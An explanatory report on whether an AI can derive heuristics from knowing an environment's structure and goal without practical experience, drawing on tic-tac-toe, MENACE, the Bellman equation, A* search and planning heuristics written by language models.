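# Does an AI need practical experience to acquire heuristics, or is knowing the environment's structure enough?

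## The question and the ideas it depends on

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing an action without working out every consequence. For example, "take the centre square" is a heuristic for tic-tac-toe. AI researchers disagree about how a system can acquire such rules.

Someone who has read the rules of tic-tac-toe but never played it can find a reason to open in the centre by counting winning lines. There are eight, and the centre square lies on four of them, a corner on three and the middle square of a side on two. Some people generalise from cases like this and argue that anyone, including an AI, who knows how an environment works and what the goal is can work out good rules of thumb for it. Others hold that the reader has learned only which moves are legal, and that skill comes from making moves and finding out which ones lead to wins.

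Thane Ruthenis posed this question in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, published on May 27, 2023, on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend). In the post, a heuristic says which action is likely to help achieve a given goal in a given environment. Ruthenis argues that a system can find that action if it has information about the structure of the environment and the goal. The opposing view is that it also needs training scenarios that show how various actions turned out. Alignment researchers care because, if trial and error is indispensable, an AI could not master a dangerous new technology without many visible attempts, during which people might stop it. The answer also matters for their own work. If nobody can learn to align a very capable AI without experimenting on one, there is little hope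 of solving the problem beforehand.

The question assumes that the system already knows the environment's structure. How it could learn that structure is a separate question, and often the harder one outside games, because no rulebook describes how a factory or a stock market behaves.

### The terms

An environment is whatever a system acts in, such as a board game, a road or a chemical plant. Its structure is the set of rules or probabilities that determine what follows from each action in each situation. The whole structure of tic-tac-toe fits on a card. Backgammon uses dice, so its structure includes a probability for each possible result. The usual notation is p(s′ | s, a), the probability that situation s′ follows when the system takes action a in situation s.

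The rules of a game can leave out part of the environment's structure. In tic-tac-toe, they determine which squares a player may mark, but not which one a particular opponent will mark. Against a careless opponent, the best move may be a trap that a careful one would avoid. The opponent's habits are therefore part of the environment for a player who wants to beat that opponent as often as possible.

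The goal is the result the system is trying to achieve. It can change while everything else stays the same. Misère tic-tac-toe has the same grid and legal moves as the ordinary game, but the first player to complete a line loses, so the usual advice to "extend your own line" now leads to losing.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and it need not be a good one. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon gave the example of numbering the legal moves and always choosing the first, a policy he called extremely poor. He also described a perfect policy, a dictionary with the correct move for every possible chess position, and estimated that it would need about 10^43 entries.

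A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation onward. Shannon's example for chess gives a side 200 points for its king, so that checkmate outweighs everything else, 9 for its queen, 5 for each rook, 3 for each bishop or knight and 1 for each pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn with one of several weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. It then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated in the same way. A program can turn such a function into a policy by choosing the legal move that leads to the highest-scoring position.

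Some games have a value function that is both exact and quick to compute. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can force a win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move would lose against correct play. Nobody knows a simple exact rule like this for chess, and Shannon thought nobody ever would, because the rules of chess are so arbitrary and complicated.

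"Heuristic" is the loosest of these terms. It covers any rule or estimate that indicates which action is likely to serve a goal in a given environment, without a full calculation each time. Shannon's scoring formula is a heuristic. So is "take the centre square", although it is not a policy, since it gives no guidance once a player has taken the centre. A heuristic can come from experience or from knowledge of the environment's structure, and the literature contains examples of both. Shannon described the maxims of chess, such as putting rooks on open files, as "only generalizations from empirical evidence of numerous games". Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, included a preference for central squares in their account of how beginners play line-making games. They justified it from the rules, because a piece near the centre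 can be part of more possible winning lines.

A model is a system's internal representation of the environment's structure. A beginner who has forgotten that castling exists has an inaccurate model of chess. A system knows the structure if its model is accurate enough for the task. Programmers write some models by hand, such as the rules of chess in a chess program. Systems learn others from data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes "world models" that learn from images and video to predict how a robot's surroundings will develop. The word "model" has a different sense in "language model", which means a system trained to predict text, like the program behind a chatbot. Whether a language model also contains a model of some environment has to be judged case by case.

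### Three things called experience

In the strict sense, practical experience means taking actions in the real environment and learning from the results. For example, a child might play fifty games of tic-tac-toe against her brother and stop using the openings that lost.

A chess student who plays through old master games learns from other players' experience instead of their own. So does a program that learns from a fixed file of such games, which researchers call offline data. Somebody had to play those games for the record to exist. The learner cannot try a move that is missing from the record to see what would have happened.

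People also use the word for simulated practice, which is trial and error inside a model or a set of rules that the system already has. A player does this by imagining a few replies before moving, and a program does it by playing millions of games against itself (self-play). No information enters from outside, so whatever the system discovers was already implicit in the rules, even if nobody had noticed it. A simulation of a board game can be exact in everything except how a real opponent behaves, but a simulation of a road or a chemical plant can be wrong, and a system that practises in it will then learn its errors too.

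In this report, "practical experience" means only acting in the real environment. Looser uses of the term cause much confusion. Saying that a program "learned chess from experience" could mean that it played opponents, read their games or worked only from the rules, and the difference is important.

The experiments of Collins and colleagues include all three. The researchers made up 121 two-player games, nearly all new to the participants, by varying the board size, the number of pieces in a row that a player needs, and details such as whether diagonals count. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, before any play, estimated how likely a draw was and how often the first player would win. They had to spend at least a minute on each game and could try out moves on a blank board. For the 78 games whose correct result the researchers could compute, those results accounted for about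 62% of the variation in people's estimates. The explanation that best fitted the estimates was that people play about six quick games in their heads, looking only one move ahead, which would be simulated practice.

Another 314 people learned from a record of play by watching videos of beginners' games, which paused at three points so that viewers could mark where the player should move next. A further 302 people played against each other. They were the only participants who acted in the real environment, but even they had little chance to learn from results because they played each game once.

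Almost all of these people presumably knew tic-tac-toe or Connect Four already, and Collins and colleagues note that the games were new but of a familiar type. Someone who favours the centre of an unfamiliar board may have reasoned from its rules, or may be carrying over a habit from childhood. The experiments show that people can judge a new game sensibly before playing it, but not that they could do so without any relevant practice.

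### Three meanings of "enough"

The claim that knowing the structure is enough is also ambiguous, and people who disagree about it are sometimes defending different versions.

On the weakest reading, the structure and the goal determine which actions are good, whether or not anyone can find out which they are. Chess is an example. It has no chance or hidden information, and it must end after a finite number of moves. Shannon explained that every position therefore belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The rules alone determine which class a position is in. Shannon compared this to an existence theorem, which proves that an answer exists but may give no practical way to find it.

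A stronger reading requires that some procedure could compute the answer from the structure. In chess, such a procedure would list every possible continuation to the end of the game and mark each ending as a win, a loss or a draw. It would then work backward, marking each earlier position on the assumption that both players always pick their best move. The starting position's mark is the result of perfect play.

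Rules can fix an answer even when no procedure exists for finding it. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic*, showed that this is true even of a game that people play in tournaments. Magic: The Gathering is a trading card game with more than 20,000 different cards. They found an arrangement of cards that carries out the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. Creatures on the table stand for the symbols in the machine's memory, and a creature's strength marks how far its symbol is from the point where the machine is reading. Cards whose effects go off when a creature dies serve as the program. The rules force every remaining move, and the first player wins if and only if the machine eventually stops.

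The halting problem is to determine whether a given Turing machine will ever stop, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can solve it for every machine. In the Magic positions that Churchill and colleagues built, the winner depends on whether such a machine stops, so no procedure can determine for every position of this kind whether the first player will win. The rules still fix the outcome, because the machine either stops or runs for ever. These positions are highly unusual, and the theorem does not rule out good heuristics for ordinary games of Magic.

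The most demanding reading, and the one that matters to an engineer, is that a real system could get from the structure to the answer in reasonable time. Tic-tac-toe meets this standard easily. For chess, Shannon estimated in 1950 that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120. A machine that examined a million of these variations every second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Computers have become vastly faster since then, and there are cleverer methods than listing every variation, but in September 2026 a full solution of chess was still only a prediction, made by Elon Musk according to Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*.

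All of this concerns perfect play, but a heuristic can be good without being perfect. Shannon set aside perfect chess as impractical and merely legal chess as trivial, and aimed for skilful play in between. The same three readings apply to heuristics, which often take far less computation to work out. Counting the winning lines in tic-tac-toe, for example, takes a few seconds.

A short cut of that kind can mislead, however. In misère tic-tac-toe, where completing a line loses, the centre is a safe opening move, even though it seems the worst choice by the same count because it lies on the most lines. After taking the centre, the first player can answer every move by marking the square directly opposite. A line through the centre can then never fill up with the first player's marks, because its two ends belong to different players. Any other line the first player completed would mirror one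 the opponent had completed a move earlier, which would already have lost the opponent the game. This argument uses only the rules, though few people would see it at a glance.

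## The view that knowing the structure is enough

The case against needing practice starts from a definition. Ruthenis describes a heuristic as a recorded statistical correlation between an action and success at a given goal in a given environment. In notation adopted here for convenience, let E be the environment's structure, G the goal and H the heuristic. What information does a system need in order to compute H? It clearly needs E and G, since a move that wins ordinary tic-tac-toe loses the misère version. If it needs nothing else, then

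H = f(E, G)

where f stands for whatever procedure turns the two inputs into a rule of thumb. The opposing view adds a third input, H = f(E, G, T), where T is a set of training scenarios.

Ruthenis sees no role for T. The system doesn't need T to learn how the environment behaves, because the argument assumes that it already knows. Everything in T also came from E, so a system with a complete and correct E gains no information about which actions tend to succeed by watching some of them succeed, just as someone who is certain that a coin is fair learns nothing more about the coin by watching ten tosses. Thinking through imaginary cases may help a system whose understanding of the environment is incomplete, but Ruthenis counts that as part of working out E.

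The post gives two examples. A person who had forgotten tic-tac-toe and heard the rules again would see at once that the centre is a good opening, without playing imaginary games that began with random moves. And a mathematician who learned some new theorems in a familiar field would fit them into what they already knew rather than test them on random strings of symbols. Some playing around might follow, but most of the work would already be done.

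Ruthenis adds that science would be impossible if people could only generate ideas at random and discard the failures, because there are too many possible ideas. Ruthenis also points out that people cope with some dangers in which the first mistake is fatal, so they cannot have learned by making that mistake. But this doesn't show that they learned without anyone's experience, because they could have learned from other people's deaths or from milder versions of the same danger.

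### The exact result

For a large class of environments, mathematicians have had a precise version of this argument since the 1950s. It applies where the next situation depends only on the present situation and the action, with known probabilities, and where each step brings a known reward. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The best achievable total from situation s, written V(s), satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

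V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is, as before, the probability of reaching s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Σ sums over the possible next situations, weighted by their probability, and "max" takes the highest result among the actions. An action that achieves this maximum is a best action in s, so anyone who has V also has a best policy.

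For example, a machine might earn 10 a day when its operator runs it hard and 6 when the operator runs it gently. Gentle running never breaks it. Each day of hard running has a 50% chance of breaking it, and repairs take up the whole next day, when it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, if the operator always runs it gently, a working machine is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.9² × 6 + … = 60. A broken one is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, because it will be working again a day later. Running the machine hard for one day and gently ever after would be worth 10 + 0.9 × (½ × 60 + ½ × 54) = 61.3, which is more than 60, so always running it gently cannot be the best policy. Solving the equation in full gives a working machine a value of about 69 and shows that the best policy is to run it hard. If the chance of a breakdown were above about 74%, the best policy would be to run it gently.

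The calculation used two probabilities and a few rewards, and nobody had to run the machine. More generally, when there are finitely many situations and actions, rewards are finite and γ is below 1, exactly one function V satisfies the equation, and a computer can find it without sampling any experience. It starts from any guess, puts the guess into the right-hand side and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ at 0.9, a hundred rounds shrink it to under 0.003% of its original size. The procedure does need the probability of a breakdown, one half in this example, and an operator might well have to break some machines to learn it.

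### Tic-tac-toe by three routes

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that we can check what heuristic each method produces. The quickest method is to count the winning lines through each square, which ranks the centre first, the corners second and the sides last.

A slower way is to work through the whole tree of possible games of noughts and crosses. The mathematician Norman Do puts their number at 255,168, which a computer can easily check. Symmetry reduces the nine first moves to three (centre, corner and side). With perfect play, all three have the same exact value, a draw, so there is no reason to prefer the centre against a perfect opponent.

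Openings differ in how easily the opponent can go wrong. In *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, adapted from his 1957 column, Martin Gardner called the corner the strongest opening because only one of the eight possible replies, the centre, avoids a forced loss. For example, if the first player takes the top left corner and the opponent takes the bottom right, the first player can take the top right, which forces a block in the top row. The first player then takes the bottom left, threatening both the left column and a diagonal, and the opponent can block only one. Four of the eight replies are safe after a centre opening (the corners), and four are also safe after a side opening, so by this test the centre is no better than the side, which came last in the line count.

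How much this matters depends on the opponent. If the opponent chooses squares at random, the probabilities of its moves can go into the Bellman equation, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A first player who opens in a corner and then plays optimally wins with probability 191/192. Opening in the centre is also very good, with a winning probability of 95/96, but it fails to win twice as often.

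Real beginners do not move at random, and Gardner showed that a bad move can be the best one against them. Suppose a beginner opens at the bottom middle and a machine replies in the top right corner. An expert would take the bottom right corner and win. A beginner is more likely to take the middle-left square. The machine can then take the bottom right corner, followed by the centre, and threaten both diagonals. Whether this gamble is worthwhile depends on which mistakes beginners tend to make, and the rules don't determine that.

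The third route is to learn by playing. In about 1960 Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, built MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned the game by trial and error. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes 287 boxes, one for each position that the opening player could face, counting rotations and reflections as the same. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counted 304 such positions when he simulated the machine for his essay *Machine Learning Explained*, as did everyone else whose reconstruction he could find.

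Each box held beads whose colours stood for squares. To move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it and played the square matching the bead that came out. The opening box started with four beads of each colour, and boxes for later stages with three, two and one. After a loss, the operator removed the bead drawn for each move. After a draw, the operator put each drawn bead back with one extra of the same colour, and after a win with three extra. Moves that had led to good results became more likely. The last boxes held the fewest beads, so they changed fastest. This suited Michie because the latest moves were the most likely to be responsible for the result.

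Gardner's 1962 column *How to build a game-learning machine* describes MENACE's first tournament, which lasted 220 games over two days against Michie. MENACE lost easily at first, but after "17 moves" (presumably games) it had given up every opening except the corner, and from the twentieth game it drew consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it, and stopped after losing eight games out of ten.

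One tournament is not enough to conclude that practice found the corner opening where the line count had missed it. The opening box held twelve beads at the start, so a few early defeats could have removed all the beads for the centre by chance, and the openings are equal against good play.

Brooks could not reproduce such fast progress, and suspected that Michie had chosen his games to teach the machine. He trained simulated versions of MENACE for 4,000 games each against one of three opponents, then tested each version against all three. One opponent moved at random, another played perfectly, and the third played perfectly except for a random move a quarter of the time. He also tested a player that had learned nothing and followed two rules: complete a line if possible, and otherwise block the opponent's line if necessary. When neither rule applied, it moved at random.

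| Player (wins / draws / losses, in %) | Against random play | Against perfect play | Against play with some errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE, untrained | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| MENACE, trained on random play | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| MENACE, trained on perfect play | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| MENACE, trained on play with some errors | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |
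| Two rules, no training | 86 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 82 / 18 | 51 / 37 / 13 |

The two rules follow almost immediately from the goal. They did as well against a random opponent as MENACE did after 4,000 games against one, and they lost far less often to the perfect player. This result supports Ruthenis's view, but MENACE is an unusually poor learner. It has no concept of a line, so what it learns in one box never carries over to another. Brooks points out that a child already has that concept from seeing many things in rows. The version of MENACE that trained against a fallible opponent also did better than the two rules against all three opponents, so it had learned something from experience that the rules leave out. A search of the whole game tree would have found that too, without any games being played.

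### What people see at a glance

Of these routes, only counting lines fits the claim that a good opening is obvious at a glance, and it leads to a good move for a doubtful reason. It also depends on the grid. In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, Jiajie Zhang (1993) gave each of 80 students one of four equivalent versions of tic-tac-toe. In the ordinary version, players coloured circles on a grid. In another, they took turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that added up to 15 won. The numbers can be arranged in a square so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, with 5 in the centre and the even numbers in the corners. Every move in one game therefore has an exact counterpart in the other.

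In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1998), students played noughts and crosses against a computer, either on the usual grid or as a game of picking three numbers that add up to 15. The computer always went first and took a corner, or an even number in the number version, so the only safe reply was the centre, or 5. Over their first ten games, students who saw the grid chose this reply much more often than those who saw the numbers. The paper reports that people playing the number version tend to pick large numbers such as 9. Large numbers seem to bring them closer to 15, but 9 belongs to only two winning sums (9 + 5 + 1 and 9 + 4 + 2), while 5 belongs to four.

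Both groups knew the complete rules and the goal, so E and G were the same for both. Getting from E and G to H took less work on the grid, where players can do most of it by looking. With the numbers, a player has to list the sums, and few people do. The rules determined which first reply was safe in both versions, but that reply was easier to see on the grid.

The experiments of Collins and colleagues give better support to the idea that beginners get their rules of thumb from the rules of a game. Their model of a beginner, which looks only one move ahead, scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's. Anyone who understands the rules could construct such a score. In 37 of 41 games, this model explained people's moves better than either random choice or an expert model that searches deeper. It did less well on misère games and on tic-tac-toe, which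 the participants were already familiar with.

### Why practice can seem essential

Ruthenis gives two reasons why so many people would think practice is necessary even if it strictly isn't. The first is that practice is often the easiest way to discover an environment's structure. Outside games, people usually have to infer the rules from how things turn out. They usually learn the structure and what to do at the same time, so they come to think of the two as one process.

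The second reason, Ruthenis argues, is that abstract reasoning is a recent product of evolution and the human brain devotes much less computing power to slow, deliberate reasoning (what psychologists often call System 2) than to fast, intuitive thinking (System 1). Working out a new environment by reasoning therefore takes people longer than practising in it, and the result can be too slow to use. In the middle of a fight, for example, nobody can deliberately plan each muscle movement. A superintelligent AI would have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning, so Ruthenis expects it to depend on practice much less than people do.

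Both reasons explain the belief, but they also mean that a good deal of it is right. Practice is often the sensible way to get E (the first reason), and working out H from E and G can take more thinking than a person can do (the second). Whether an AI could do that much thinking depends on the task as well as on the AI.

Ruthenis goes further and identifies this step with general intelligence. Ruthenis's earlier post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, describes general intelligence as, among other things, a "heuristics generator". This is a part of the mind that receives an environment and quickly arrives at guidelines for doing well in it, without much trial and error. It also needs a goal for the guidelines to serve, and the post compares running it without one to a search with an empty query. The goal can be anything and can change from moment to moment. Such a mind may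 still use habits learned from experience, but only after judging that they suit the situation.

The heuristics generator is f in the formula. MENACE has only a store of results, so if the goal changed to misère tic-tac-toe, it would have to unlearn its habits one lost game at a time. A system with a working f would take in the new goal and produce new rules. But the description does not explain how f works or how much computation it needs. The post's evidence that such a generator can exist is that humans have one. People do adapt to new games quickly, but they can draw on games they already know, and adapting "without much trial and error" may still involve some.

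### How much the argument proves

One commenter on Ruthenis's post complained that it merely asserts the point in dispute. That is partly fair. If a heuristic is defined as a correlation between actions and success in a given environment, then a full description of the environment and the goal already contains it. The conclusion follows from the definition and needs no evidence. This establishes the weakest of the three senses of "enough", in which the structure and the goal determine which heuristics are good.

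However, the formula in this definition strictly needs another input, the user's computing power. A rule of thumb is useful because it saves calculation, so its value depends on who is using it. "Take the centre" helps a child but is useless to a program that can search every possible game in a moment. Adding this input does not support the view that an AI needs practical experience, because computing power is not a training scenario.

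The second sense requires a procedure that computes the answer. The Bellman equation provides one when the situations and actions are finite in number and the probabilities are known. Some environments with exact rules have no such procedure. For example, no procedure can decide certain positions in Magic: The Gathering. Ruthenis moves from "settled by E and G" to "computable from E and G" without noting the difference, though it rarely matters in practice because few real tasks resemble those positions.

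The post's larger conclusions depend on the third sense, in which a real system can get the answer in reasonable time. An AI that mastered a new technology at the first attempt would have to work out its heuristics in time to use them. The argument does not establish that this is possible beyond small cases such as tic-tac-toe, because the Bellman procedure has to visit every situation, and in chess or in a factory there are far too many. Any practical f must take shortcuts, and a proof that an answer exists does not guarantee that a good shortcut exists.

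In response to commenters, Ruthenis restated the core claim that practical experience is useful only to the extent that it reveals the environment's structure. An engineer could in principle build a working rocket on the first attempt, without testing a prototype, by learning the relevant physics from small experiments that have nothing to do with rockets. People don't do this because it would usually cost far too much. Small experiments are still actions in the real world, so this version of the claim no longer implies that thought alone can produce skill, only that the necessary experience need not come from the task itself.

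Even this restated claim needs a qualification if practice includes simulated practice. Michie also had a version of his machine programmed on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second. When both sides learned, they went from random moves to near-expert play in a few hundred games. The program contained the rules of tic-tac-toe from the start, so the games added nothing to its knowledge of the structure. They helped because playing and adjusting carried out the calculation from E and G to H, or at least enough of it to play well.

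## How heuristics are derived from a description of a problem

One way to derive a heuristic from an environment's rules is to solve an easier problem and use its solution as a guide. Computer programs have done this for decades, and their success is the best technical support for the view that a system can work out heuristics without practical experience. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this method central to his account of how people and machines plan.

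Wentworth argues that planners narrow down their options step by step, contrary to the common picture in which they think of whole plans, evaluate each one and discard the bad ones. For example, someone who needs groceries has little free time, so they first look for a gap in their calendar. Shops are plentiful, so they then pick whichever is nearest to where they will be, and they leave the exact route for later. Each step rules out many plans that the shopper never has to consider individually.

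The general method is problem relaxation. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves what remains, uses that solution to narrow down the options, and then restores the other constraints. These steps aren't specific to shopping, and they produce a different heuristic for each problem. Relaxation is therefore a concrete example of f, the procedure for deriving heuristics that Ruthenis assumed without explaining how it might work.

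A commenter asked Wentworth whether this only moves the guessing to a lower level, since the shopper still has to try out some gaps in the calendar. He replied that guessing works badly when a problem has many dimensions, or more precisely when solutions are a tiny fraction of the possibilities, but is fine once the problem has been reduced to a few dimensions. Suppose a plan consists of six choices, each with ten options, only one of which is right. There are a million possible plans, but a planner who can check each choice separately needs at most 60 guesses. Wentworth thinks most of the work is in breaking a large problem into small ones. But the saving is only this large if the choices are independent. If nobody can tell whether one choice is right until the other five are in place, the planner may have to try up to a million plans.

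### The eight-puzzle

The usual textbook example of relaxation is the eight-puzzle, a 3×3 tray with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square, one at a time, until they are in the required order. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use this case in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*:

| Start | Goal |
|---|---|
| 7 2 4 | · 1 2 |
| 5 · 6 | 3 4 5 |
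| 8 3 1 | 6 7 8 |

The shortest solution to this sliding-tile puzzle takes 26 moves. The rules allow a tile to move from one square to another if the squares are adjacent and the destination is empty. A relaxed version of the puzzle can drop either condition or both.

If tiles could move to any square, adjacent or not and empty or not, a player could put each tile straight where it belongs. The number of moves would equal the number of misplaced tiles, which is 8 here. If the square must be adjacent but need not be empty, tiles can slide over one another, and each needs as many moves as it has rows and columns to cross. The total, called the Manhattan distance, is 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 18 for tiles 1 to 8. If the square must be empty but need not be adjacent, tiles can jump into the gap from anywhere, and the puzzle takes 8 jumps.

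None of these estimates can be too high. Any solution to the real puzzle still works when a condition is removed, so the shortest solution to the relaxed puzzle cannot be longer than the shortest solution to the real one.

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the best-known method for using such estimates, A* (pronounced "A star"), in 1968. For every position n that it has reached, A* calculates

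score(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves made so far and h(n) is the estimated number still to go. It always continues from the position with the lowest score. In the example, the player can begin by moving the 2, 3, 5 or 6. Moving the 2 takes it further from its target and raises the Manhattan distance to 19, for a score of 1 + 19 = 20. Any of the other three moves lowers the distance to 17, for a score of 18, so A* leaves the 2 alone for now. The count of misplaced tiles is no help at this point, because all eight tiles are still in the wrong place after any of the four moves.

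When h never overestimates, A* always finds a shortest solution. No position on the shortest route scores more than that route's length. A longer solution would score more, so A* would finish the shortest route instead of accepting the longer one.

Better estimates greatly reduce the amount of searching. In the third edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig give averages for random puzzles. When the shortest solution took 12 moves, A* generated 227 positions with the misplaced-tile count and 73 with the Manhattan distance. At 24 moves, the figures were 39,135 and 1,641. Iterative deepening, which uses no heuristic, generated about 3.6 million positions for the 12-move puzzles. This comparison exaggerates A*'s advantage, because iterative deepening generates the same positions repeatedly, and only 181,440 can be reached from any given start. The Manhattan distance is derived from the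 rules alone, without any practice at the puzzle.

The idea goes back at least to the 1984 book *Heuristics* by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl treated such estimates as information from simplified models of a problem, and discussed how a machine could produce them by deleting conditions from a formal description. Russell and Norvig report that ABSOLVER, a program Armand Prieditis described in 1993, did this and found a better heuristic for the eight-puzzle than any known before, as well as the first useful one for Rubik's Cube.

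The program still has to decide which conditions to drop. With two conditions, it can try every combination and use the highest of the resulting estimates, since none is ever too high. But each additional condition doubles the number of combinations, and a relaxed problem is useful only if it is much easier to solve than the original.

### What happens when the goal changes

Wentworth also argues that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. The laws of physics, human laws and limited time constrain nearly everything a person does, and the same few constraints tend to be the tightest whatever the person wants. For example, someone with little free time benefits from finding a slot in the calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting, a film or an afternoon of reading. Similarly, a player who wants the tiles in a different order has to recalculate the Manhattan distances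 but can use the same method.

This is most plausible for goals of the same kind, such as reaching different cities or arranging tiles in different orders. It fails when the game changes from ordinary to misère tic-tac-toe, which differ only in their goals.

Where Wentworth is right, practice also becomes more valuable, because a system that has learned a heuristic by trial and error while pursuing one goal could reuse it for many others without working anything out from the rules. Wentworth accepts this as another way for a planner to handle a wide range of goals.

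### Planning programs

Researchers in automated planning have turned relaxation into a routine procedure. They usually describe problems in a formal language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A domain file lists the available actions and the kinds of facts that can be true. A task file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which add some facts and delete others.

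*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a planetary rover that collects soil. The rover can take a sample if it is in the right place, has the right equipment and has an empty store. Taking the sample adds the facts that the rover has a soil analysis and that its store is full, and deletes the fact that its store is empty.

A common relaxation ignores all deletions, so whatever becomes true stays true. After its first sample, the rover's store would be both full and empty, and the rover could keep collecting. Suppose the rover has a single store, needs samples from two places and is already at one of them. The real task takes four actions: taking a sample, emptying the store, driving and taking the other sample. The relaxed task takes three, because the rover never has to empty the store.

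The FF ("Fast-Forward") heuristic, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, applies this idea to any task in such a language. It starts from the facts that are true now and adds every fact that the possible actions could make true. It repeats this step, without deleting anything, until all the goals have appeared. Then it works backward, choosing an action that achieves each goal, an action for each precondition of that action, and so on until it reaches facts that are already true. The estimate is the number of actions chosen, or the sum of their weights if actions are weighted differently. Unlike the Manhattan distance, this estimate can be too high, because FF does not look for the shortest relaxed plan, which could take far too long.

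FF needs no training or examples. Given the file for a domain that nobody has tried, it can estimate the distance to the goal from any situation. This is strong evidence against the claim that useful heuristics can only come from trial and error in the environment where they will be used. Programs for general game playing face a similar task, since they receive the rules of a new game shortly before they play it. The people who develop heuristics like FF do rely on experience. Gestrin and Seipp (2026) write in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* that FF and two other leading heuristics each took years of theoretical work and manual tuning. But that experience was with planning in general, and the resulting program can be used in a new domain without further practice.

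Ignoring deletions works badly when a task is hard because of them. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten loose nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once. In the relaxed version, a used spanner stays usable, so one is enough for all the nuts, and FF gives the planner no reason to pick up a second while the worker can still reach one.

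### Heuristics written by language models

A person who read the description of Spanner would soon see that the worker needs one spanner for each nut. Corrêa and colleagues tested whether language models could use a description similarly. They asked several models to write a heuristic for each domain as a short Python program. The prompt included the domain file, the smallest and largest tasks from a training set, sample heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planning software and a checklist of common mistakes.

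The researchers made the same request 25 times for each domain, ran the 25 resulting programs on the training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. A planner then used that program as its heuristic in greedy best-first search, which always continues from the situation with the lowest estimate and, unlike A*, ignores the number of steps already taken. A poor heuristic can slow this search but cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner checks every action against the rules.

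The test set had 90 tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many were much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, where the planner has to restack blocks, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. With heuristics by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, the planner solved 373 of the 720 tasks, while with FF it solved 243. Papernotes' summary of *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, from a website of machine-written summaries, breaks the totals down by domain:

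| Domain (90 tasks each) | No heuristic | FF | DeepSeek R1's heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 22 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 |
| All | 120 | 243 | 373 |

In Spanner, FF did no better than a search without a heuristic, as expected from its relaxation. DeepSeek R1's program matched spanners to nuts and solved more than twice as many tasks as FF. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can trap themselves because they must not drive over wet tiles, DeepSeek R1's program did worse than FF.

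These totals depend heavily on the software. The planner in this experiment, Pyperplan, is written in Python and runs slowly. Gestrin and Seipp found that FF solved 350 of 720 tasks from the same competition in a fast C++ planner with 30 minutes for each task. That is 107 more than FF solved in Pyperplan, a gain almost as large as the 130-task lead DeepSeek R1's heuristics had over it there. DeepSeek's heuristics might also solve more tasks in the faster planner, so only comparisons within one planner are reliable.

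Corrêa and colleagues chose this approach because language models were poor at producing plans directly. On the same test, DeepSeek R1 solved only 174 tasks when it wrote the plans itself. But *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that three newer models each matched or beat every conventional planner in Childsnack and Spanner, working only from the domain and task files, two examples from other domains and a checklist. Even so, a heuristic written as a program is easier to study than a finished plan, which shows little about how the model found it. Researchers can read the program and run it on new tasks.

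### How much the trial runs contributed

DeepSeek R1's score came from trial and error as well as reading, because the researchers tried out 25 programs per domain before choosing one. This practice was simulated. According to Papernotes, the results improved most as the number of candidates rose from one to five.

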